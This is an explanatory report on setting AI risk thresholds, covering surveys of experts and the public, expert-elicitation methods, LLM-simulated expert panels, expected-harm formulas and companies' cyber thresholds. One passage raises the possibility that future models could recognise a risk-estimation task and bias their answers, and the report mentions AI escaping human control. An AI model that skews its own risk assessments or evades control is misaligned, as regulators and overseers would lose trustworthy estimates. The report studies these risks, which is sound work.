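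Of the six groups, participants were least enthusiastic about input from the general public, which scored 0.66. Academic and research institutions scored 1.43, civil society 1.28, intergovernmental organisations 1.19, AI companies 1.12 and the people most affected by the risks 1.04.

Participants had no clear favourite among the ways to justify a risk limit. Expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) received almost equal, mild support, while revealed preferences received none (−0.02). Participants also agreed that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82), so even those who favoured borrowing them probably had reservations.

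The answers on how many limits to set are hard to reconcile. Participants supported each part of Britain's three-band system: the upper limit (1.25), the lower limit (0.91) and the ALARP duty between them (0.90). But when the researchers asked whether there should be two tiers of risk threshold, as there are in that system, the mean was 0.02. Nearly a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed, and another 9% said they didn't know. Many participants may not have connected the questions.

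Experts also cared more about whether outsiders could check a threshold (1.56, the highest score in the survey) than about whether it was expressed as a number (0.62). They thought a company should look more closely at a model before releasing it if the model exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but were evenly balanced on an automatic ban (0.00), mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable. They favoured capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01), but had little enthusiasm for training compute thresholds (0.28).

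People in the private sector differed from everyone else on several points. Schuett and colleagues report these five gaps, rounded here to one decimal place:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute thresholds to find systems that need more scrutiny | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Set separate thresholds for models whose weights are broadly available | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.3 |
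| The weaknesses of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The last gap matters most for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because a company that sets a capability threshold without basing it on a risk threshold hasn't stated the maximum risk it will accept. But only about a fifth of the participants, roughly 25 people, came from the private sector, and some of them may work for firms that don't train frontier models. The gaps are therefore weak evidence about frontier developers.

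Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. The sample was small and every question was optional. Participants may have understood terms such as "enforceable" in different ways, and four thought the survey's design did not suit diverse viewpoints. The researchers never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they are. The survey invited people who work on AI, so the results show little about what reactor engineers or aircraft certifiers would want if they helped set thresholds.

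The OECD also invited anyone to comment through its website between July and October 2024. Only 45 people responded, and at least three had also taken the expert survey. Twelve emphasised expert assessment as a way to set thresholds and eight emphasised public consultation. One objected to risk thresholds, arguing that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The organisers advertised the consultation by email, on LinkedIn and on the OECD's AI site, so it probably reached few people who didn't already follow AI policy.

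### How much AI risk would the public accept?

Australian researchers asked the public more directly how much AI risk is acceptable, in a survey of 933 Australians described in Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). The survey's technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Of those surveyed, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

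A limit would be difficult to derive from these answers because they depend heavily on what the question offers in return for the risk. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. A 1% chance of catastrophe is 300,000 times as high, yet about half of the people surveyed did not rule it out when the question offered large benefits.

Noetel, who argues for stronger regulation, also calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, the equivalent of five airliners crashing every day. The calculation takes forecasts of a possible catastrophe by 2100 and spreads the deaths evenly over time, so it is only as reliable as those forecasts. Readers could easily mistake the result for a count of deaths that are already happening.

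American opinion is harder to interpret. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps people say "likely" without quite believing it, or see no way for their vote to make a difference. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. Neither result sets a limit on acceptable risk, but together they suggest that a regulator can't infer one from how worried the public is.

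There is better evidence that people don't want companies to decide alone. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In the United States, Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, although that question covers every business that uses AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 272 experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and governance bodies.

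### What consent changed in nuclear waste siting

Governments can also let the people who bear a risk refuse it. This can make a big difference, as it has in the search for places to bury nuclear waste.

In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to investigate for a national nuclear waste repository, against the state's wishes. Nevada's governor vetoed the project in 2002, as the law allowed. Congress overrode him, but the state kept fighting. The Obama administration moved to abandon the project in 2010, after the government had spent billions of dollars on it, and Yucca Mountain has never received any waste.

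Finnish law gives the local council a veto that the national government cannot override. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power plant, voted to accept a repository. Parliament approved the plan the following year, and the government granted a construction licence in 2015.

After protests against test drilling in the 1980s, Sweden's nuclear waste company began looking for municipalities willing to consider hosting a repository. Voters in Storuman and Malå turned the company down in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and it went elsewhere. Östhammar, which already had a nuclear plant, agreed to an investigation. Its council gave final consent in 2020, and the government approved the repository in 2022.

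National regulators kept control of the technical safety standards under the consent requirement, but the companies had to persuade local people, and a refusal ruled out one site instead of the whole programme. Consent was probably not the only reason for the difference. Eurajoki and Östhammar already depended on nuclear power for jobs and knew the industry well, while Nevada had no nuclear power plant.

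AI has no equivalent of Eurajoki, because a dangerous model could harm people anywhere and no local council can refuse it on their behalf. A national parliament could refuse a model on behalf of its own citizens, but they would still be exposed to models released abroad. The Nevada case is easier to apply to AI. If a government or developer invites the public to help set a threshold but can ignore the answer, people will have little reason to accept the result.

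### Does the public know enough?

Some participants in the OECD survey warned that members of the public, including those most affected, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute usefully. This is a fair objection to asking a random group of citizens to estimate risks, such as how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen.

But people can have sound reasons for rejecting a risk that experts consider small. In research by Slovic and his colleagues, lay people gave low estimates of how many deaths nuclear power causes in an average year and still rated it as one of the most serious risks. They worried about a rare disaster, whereas the experts' ratings followed average deaths more closely. Professional regulators wrote the Dutch rule on large accidents, which reflects a similar concern.

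People need to understand the consequences of a choice, and a short survey gives them little chance to. A citizens' assembly gives randomly selected people time to question experts and discuss the answers before they make recommendations. In early 2024, for example, a panel of 60 people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing AI and made recommendations for European policy. Nobody asked them to choose a risk limit, and no assembly is known to have set one for AI.

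An assembly would probably do better with concrete choices than with probabilities. For example, its members might consider whether to delay a model that could bring forward a cancer treatment by two years, if the delay would halve a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. After several choices, specialists could work out what limit the answers imply and which existing models would exceed it. The members could then change their minds, much as the NRC revised its safety goals after a trial. This would avoid the main weakness of surveys, because members would be told what they would give up with each choice. But whoever selects the experts and writes the briefing papers would have a lot of influence, so an AI developer should not organise the assembly alone.

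## Combining the judgements of experts who disagree

A regulator that has set a risk limit for AI needs an estimate of the risk to compare with it. Most of the catastrophes that AI thresholds are meant to prevent have never happened, so the estimate has to come largely from experts, who often disagree. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts and combining them. Safety analysts have used it for decades, for example to estimate how often a strong earthquake will shake a nuclear plant. It leaves a record of who took part, what evidence they relied on and how the organisers combined their answers, although it can't guarantee that the experts are right. Outsiders can use this record to challenge a particular step instead of accepting or rejecting the whole estimate.

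### Why the averaging rule matters

In a hypothetical example, four experts estimate the yearly probability that a new AI model will cause a particular catastrophe. Their estimates are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The regulator's limit is 1 in 1,000.

Arithmetic mean: (0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.0028

Geometric mean: the fourth root of (0.01 × 0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.0003

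The arithmetic mean is nearly three times the limit, while the geometric mean is less than a third of it, so whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on which mean is used.

The arithmetic mean suits a regulator who thinks that one of the four experts is right but has no idea which. The true risk then has a one in four chance of being 1 in 100, which accounts for 90% of the mean. The geometric mean suits a regulator who sees the answers as rough measurements of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

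The most worried expert strongly influences the arithmetic mean. If that expert's estimate rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, the arithmetic mean would nearly double, but the geometric mean would rise by only about a fifth. The geometric mean is more sensitive to extremely low estimates. If one expert answered zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others answered.

For severe harms the arithmetic mean is probably easier to defend, because it still gives weight to a credible warning from one expert. The NRC specified mean estimates for its 1986 safety goals. The organisers should choose a rule before they see the experts' answers, so that anyone who dislikes the result can't look for a rule that reverses it.

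### Delphi and IDEA

Some disagreements shrink once experts see each other's reasons. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to allow this without the pressures of an ordinary meeting. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

1. The experts read the same briefing and each write down an estimate with reasons, without consulting the others.
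2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons behind unusually high or low answers.
3. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

Delphi's anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi and found that it was more accurate than a simple average of independent answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, and less accurate in two. It also did better than ordinary group discussion in five of eight comparisons. But many of the experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, which is a very different task from estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

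Delphi is also slow. Lorenz and Fritz say a typical three-round study takes three to four months. Agreement can be hard to interpret too, because experts who move towards the group's average may have been persuaded by a better argument or may just dislike being the odd one out.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified form of Delphi that doesn't require agreement. The experts first investigate the question alone and answer it. They then discuss their differences and each give a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the results mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

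In IDEA, each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Suppose an expert expects between 10 and 40 attacks next year, with a best guess of 20, and is 70% confident in that range. Another expert might be 95% confident in a similar range, so the organisers need to convert both ranges to the same confidence level. To get a 90% range for the first expert, they can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/70, which gives roughly 7 to 46 attacks.

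The discussion in IDEA seems to make answers more accurate, according to research by Anca Hanea and others cited in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). But IDEA still usually gives each participant equal weight, including those who are badly overconfident.

### Weights earned on test questions

The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers ask experts about the quantity they want to estimate and about related quantities whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, an elicitation on how much disease comes from food, the ideal test question has an answer that becomes available only after the experts have responded.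 The experts can't look it up, but they should be able to give a sensible range.

For each question, an expert usually gives a central estimate, a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth is above it. Over 20 test questions, about two of the true values should fall outside the expert's ranges. If eight do, the expert is overconfident and gets a very low score for statistical accuracy. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because a range as wide as zero to a billion attacks next year is almost certain to contain the true value but tells us very little.

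In another study for the World Health Organization, *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, analysts weighted each expert by multiplying their scores for accuracy and narrowness, then scaled the weights to add up to one. Accuracy scores vary much more than narrowness scores, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. Experts below a cut-off for accuracy got no weight.

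Such weights could change the result for the four experts in the invented example. Suppose the two with the most extreme answers did badly on the test questions and received 5% of the weight each, while the other two received 45% each. The weighted arithmetic mean would be about 0.000996, just below the limit of 0.001, compared with 0.0028 with equal weights.

The classical model has better evidence of accuracy than most elicitation methods because researchers can calculate the weights from some of its test questions and see how well the weighted panel answers the rest. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* describes such a check on 62 studies and presents the results as clear support for performance weights, though it comes from researchers who use the method. In a later check that Cooke co-wrote, performance weights beat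 equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found a much less convincing advantage in a smaller set of studies.

Performance weights therefore probably help on average, at least when the test questions resemble the real one. The checks can't show how much the weights help on the real question, because its answer usually remains unknown.

### The rival earthquake studies and SSHAC

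In 1886 an earthquake devastated Charleston, South Carolina, and geologists have struggled to explain why it happened there. In 1982 the US Geological Survey told the NRC that it could not rule out a similar earthquake elsewhere along the east coast, where many nuclear plants stand. Two organisations then used experts to estimate the hazard at plants in the eastern and central United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked for the power companies.

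Livermore and EPRI both published their results in the late 1980s. Livermore's mean estimate of the hazard was several times higher than EPRI's at many sites, although the medians were closer. Regulators and companies could each cite a serious study by qualified people.

Much of the difference came from how the two organisations used their experts. Livermore questioned specialists individually and combined their answers. One of its five experts on ground motion expected much stronger shaking than the others and raised the mean, as the expert who answers 1 in 100 does in the invented example. EPRI used six teams that each covered several disciplines and worked from a shared set of data. When Livermore questioned its experts again with a better procedure in the early 1990s, its estimates fell closer to EPRI's.

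The NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how to run such studies. Its 1997 report concluded that differences in procedure often explained conflicting results better than differences in the science. The process it recommended, which also goes by the name SSHAC, has several levels of effort. In the more demanding versions, the participants proceed roughly as follows:

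1. At a first workshop, they identify the questions that matter most to the result and the data available on each.
2. At a second, proponents argue for their own theories and answer challenges from others.
3. Evaluators compare the theories with the data and build a model that includes the defensible ones, with a weight for each.
4. At a third workshop, they examine which judgements affect the result most, and then revise the model.

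A separate panel of reviewers follows the work from the beginning and checks that the evaluators have considered all the serious views and justified the weights they assigned.

The main difference from the methods above is that proponents and evaluators have separate roles. A proponent may defend one theory as strongly as the evidence allows. An evaluator has to set aside their own preferences and represent what the informed technical community would think if everyone had seen the same evidence. The same scientist can take both roles at different times, as long as everyone knows which one applies.

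Evaluators in a SSHAC study try to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible views. They produce a distribution that shows the most strongly supported values, how support spreads around them, and the less likely extremes that nobody can reasonably exclude. In the invented example, they would ask why one expert says 1 in 100. If the answer depends on a mistake about the safeguards, they can give it little or no weight. If it depends on a reasonable theory that the others have overlooked, they have to include it, even if the other three experts still disagree.

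The SSHAC process helped end the dispute. In 2012 the NRC, EPRI and the Department of Energy jointly published a model of earthquake sources in the region, produced with this process, to replace those from the 1980s. But its estimates are hard to check, because the earthquakes that matter most for a plant may happen less than once in 10,000 years.

Critics also question whether SSHAC relies too much on opinion. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, argued in 2005 that a large SSHAC study of Swiss plants had added up the experts' uncertainties and overstated the hazard. Plant operators have a financial interest in lower estimates, but his demand for more comparison with recorded earthquakes was reasonable. Cooke's test questions are one way to add this kind of check.

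### Cybersecurity experts estimate the effect of AI

In a pilot published in March 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried IDEA on AI-assisted cyberattacks. They asked experts how likely a criminal group is to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. They told the experts that the chance without such help was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. They then described exercises from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and asked the experts to assume that each one in turn was the hardest the model could solve.

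They invited 20 experts on AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted, but only seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two people who had misunderstood the task. The participants who agreed to be named came from government bodies in Britain and the United States, the technology company Cisco, a cybersecurity firm, a think tank and a French research institute. They worked in two groups, with 15 minutes for each exercise, and received the same material. The experts gave these estimates after discussing four of the five exercises:

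| Hardest exercise the model can solve | Time taken by the fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a self-contained exercise, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. After the discussion, one expert in group A raised an estimate for the fourth exercise from 40% to 55%, closer to the 60% given by two colleagues. If the researchers had run only one group, they could easily have mistaken agreement within it for agreement among experts generally.

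The experts also made different assumptions about the question. Some asked how well the victim was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. A two-hour workshop left little time to settle these points.

For the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated how AI would change ten factors in a ransomware attack on a small company, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into the network. They considered each factor at five levels of AI capability, so a full set was 50 estimates per round, each with a range and reasons. Between the two rounds, they discussed their answers at an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with exceptional records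 in forecasting competitions.

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks has no obvious maximum.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. One expert's estimate was only a third of the figure for attacks without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored. An expert can be far from the average and still be right, so these checks are better at detecting inconsistency than error.

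To combine the answers, the researchers ran a computer simulation that repeatedly picked one of the nine experts at random and drew values from that expert's ranges for every part of the attack. The simulation therefore combined a pessimist's high estimate of the number of attackers with the same pessimist's estimate of damage. The researchers gave all nine experts equal weight, regardless of forecasting ability. They advise against using the exact results for decisions at this stage.

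### Language models as stand-in experts

The December study covered nine kinds of cyberattack, but the human panel estimated the effect of AI for only one. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

For the ransomware attack, which both the humans and the language model assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. The experts it simulated also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less.

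These problems affect the study's other results. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the expected damage from attacks. The simulated experts suggested that unreliable AI tools might slow attackers down, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the ranges for attacks without AI. Narrow ranges leave out rare, very costly attacks, which lowers the estimated average damage even if AI makes no difference.

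Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. They asked several models to predict AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks from the scores of other agents. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. The predictions became much worse when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, which is good evidence that the models used relevant information. But predicting one benchmark score from many others is much easier than predicting what criminals will do.

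They also repeated the SaferAI studies. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human group A by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. A model's close agreement with one group of experts therefore doesn't show that the group is right. Fritz also co-wrote the December study, so this check was not fully independent.

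Simulated experts add little diversity when they run on the same model. For the ransomware attack, the answers of different personas on one model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by 0.5 after the personas saw a summary of each other's answers. Switching to another model changed the answer by more than 4 points in both rounds. Five personas on one model are closer to one expert asked five times than to a panel, so their agreement shouldn't make anyone much more confident.

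Simulated panels seem most useful for testing the questions. In the ransomware study, the briefing listed both the share of victims who pay and the average payment. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two, although the question concerned only the payment. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasons, clarified the wording and ran the panel again, which removed most of the difference between the simulated and human answers. Reconvening human experts to do this would have been expensive.

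### When nobody has relevant experience

A 2026 workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. Its report, Jackson, Raman and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), is fairly critical of methods like those of the SaferAI researchers, some of whom helped to write it. It says that without earlier data to calibrate against, "experts struggle to give informed judgments".

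The participants regarded specialists in the relevant field as the most valid source of estimates, but few of these specialists understand AI well enough. They were unsure whether superforecasters could substitute for them on highly technical questions. Some participants wanted to explore simulated experts because human experts are scarce, while others worried about the lack of evidence that simulated experts work. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular, particularly if future models can recognise such a task and bias their answers. Policymakers may also be reluctant to trust simulated experts.

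Elicitation can work well without data on the exact event, provided the experts know about something similar. Glaciologists can draw on decades of ice sheet measurements to estimate next century's sea level. A cybersecurity expert who has investigated hundreds of break-ins has some basis for estimating how AI will affect the next one. It's much less clear whose experience is relevant to an AI system that escapes human control.

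Cooke's test questions are a partial remedy at best. An organiser could test AI researchers on predicting next year's benchmark scores, but those who do well may know nothing about how a society would respond to a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did. This suggests both underestimated technical progress, but it doesn't show which group was closer on extinction.

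The absence of past disasters provides some evidence of how likely they are. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their frequency. But this bound is weak. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in 30 years, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its yearly probability was below about 1 in 10. The same method would require about 3,000 years without an attack to show that the probability was below 1 in 1,000. AI may also have already changed the conditions that prevented such attacks.

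Experts can also agree because they share a mistake. The workshop participants favoured comparing several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Even if the models give different estimates of the total damage, they may all show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. This could help a developer decide which safeguard to build first, but a regulator who has to compare an AI model's risk with a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs a numerical estimate of that risk.

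In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks using many values they chose themselves, and suggested replacing these with results from IDEA and better data. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. An expert panel could still produce a number, but a regulator should see the full range of answers and the reasons for them. If that range extends well above and below the limit, the regulator needs a rule for who bears the burden of uncertainty. For example, it could require extra safeguards until the developer has evidence that rules out the higher estimates.

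## Turning a risk limit into tests for AI models

A developer can't tell from a risk limit alone which test results call for which safeguards. Someone has to work out which capabilities a model would need for the harm to exceed the limit.

Aircraft makers face a similar problem with software. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but nobody can run a flight-control program for a billion hours to see whether it fails once. The industry therefore converts the severity of a failure into a required amount of care. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets these requirements:

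| Worst effect of a software fault | Objectives the maker has to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 26 | 2 |

The tests also get stricter as the effect of a fault gets more serious. Suppose a program reverses an engine's thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. If a fault would have a major effect, the tests have to run every instruction in the program at least once. If the effect would be catastrophic, they also have to show that each condition can prevent the reversal by itself.

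Engineers judged that meeting 71 objectives was enough for a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours, but nobody has calculated that it achieves that rate. The safety record since then has mostly supported their judgment. But the method fails if the manufacturer misjudges how severe a failure would be. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, as less than catastrophic before such activations contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

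Capability thresholds for AI have no such safety record, so developers need another reason to believe the thresholds are set at the right level.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed a way to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, and later researchers have built on it. It has three steps:

1. Choose a limit on the probability and severity of harm.
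2. Build a risk model, an explicit chain of steps from what an AI model can do to the harm.
3. Use the risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

For example, a government might decide that AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a certain attack. If specialists estimate that the added risk would reach this limit once a model can guide a beginner through 60% of a set of laboratory tasks, 60% becomes the capability threshold. The developer can then test each new model on the tasks without estimating the risk from scratch.

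With this approach, people estimate the risk, which is the least reliable part of the work, when they have time to argue about it. It also allows the same limit, in deaths or dollars, to apply to different dangers. Otherwise a developer could unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. In 2024, companies focused more on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm than on how likely it was to do so. Koessler and colleagues point out that this can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

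Someone also has to define which harms count. A limit on harm within 12 months suits a company's yearly planning, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Koessler and colleagues don't want risk thresholds to settle decisions automatically while risk estimates are so unreliable. A company might keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible, but it gives companies an easy excuse to ignore unwelcome estimates. As one remedy, they suggest requiring a company whose model exceeds a risk threshold to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release.

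In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made recommendations on intolerable risk in eight areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. They advised aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because the evidence will remain incomplete while AI keeps changing. Some of them also worked on *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the recommendations' main criticism of current practice, that capability tests alone are not enough. A threshold also has to account for a range of attack scenarios and the harm each could cause.

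### Calculating expected harm

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues published a formula for estimating this harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt

They calculate this with and without AI and add up the differences for all types of attack. They then multiply the total by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. This multiplier is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers and lower if access is restricted. It can be above 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

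Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, each success costs the victims $10 million, and a new model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%.

Without AI: 1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million

With AI: 1,000 × 0.03 × $10 million = $300 million

Added harm with public access: $300 million − $100 million = $200 million

If the limit on added harm is $100 million a year, the developer can't give the public ordinary access. It can stay within the limit by restricting access enough to bring the multiplier down to 0.5 or less. At a multiplier of 0.25, for example, the added harm is $50 million a year.

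The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the model also encourages criminals to make 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000, the harm with AI rises to $600 million and the added harm to $500 million. A multiplier of 0.25 then reduces the added harm to $125 million, which is still above the limit.

Anterola and colleagues tried the method on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that is unusually good at cyberattacks. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divided this among ten types of attack. For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more attempts with it, a 60% success rate for the extra attempts and $4 million of harm per success:

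5,000 extra attempts × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

This counts only the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from the assumed 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion. Anterola and colleagues' general formula can include this harm, but their main calculation leaves it out.

For all ten types of attack, they estimated the following added harm:

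| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Verified customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compared these figures with $1 billion, an amount used in some American states' definitions of catastrophic risk. To get below that amount, safeguards would have to cut the harm from public access to about 1.5% of the original figure. Based on the table, releasing the model only to verified customers seems to be enough, but the multipliers behind that result are the researchers' guesses. They say only an audit could show whether a real access scheme works this well.

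### Measuring the effect of restricted access

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals. The company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and each tier removes more of the blocks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyberattacks, with five attempts at each, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results. Without programme access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, four attempts succeeded. In the middle tier, which allows simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test, the safeguards blocked nothing and 34 attempts succeeded.

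These results are much better evidence than a guess, but they cover only part of the multiplier. Anterola and colleagues divide the multiplier into the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's capability they can use, how many attacks they can attempt, and how often monitoring misses them, plus an allowance for leaks such as theft of the model. Anthropic's trials measured how much capability users can use, but not how many criminals could pass the identity checks or take over a verified customer's account.

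Fifty trials are also too few to demonstrate the reduction that Anterola and colleagues ask for. The model succeeded in 68% of attempts when nothing blocked it, so safeguards would have to lower the success rate to about 1% to cut it to 1.5% of its original value. If all 50 attempts fail, the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 6%. It would need around 300 failures in a row to rule out rates above 1%, and even then an attacker might find a phrasing that the trials didn't cover.

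### What the companies' thresholds say

A common formula is useful partly because companies describe their thresholds in such different terms. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording used by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Jackson and colleagues cover several more companies. Their thresholds for cyberattacks include these:

| Company and level | What the model has to do to cross the threshold |
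|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful security flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
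| Microsoft, High | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks to someone with low to medium skill |
| Magic, one of several criteria | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure by at least ten times |

Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger. But OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow. A model that can break into company networks could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, if too few criminals can use it to cause that much harm.

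Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 listed the danger but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues argue that the missing threshold made a practical difference in April 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High and added safeguards, but Mythos Preview, the more capable model, triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy.

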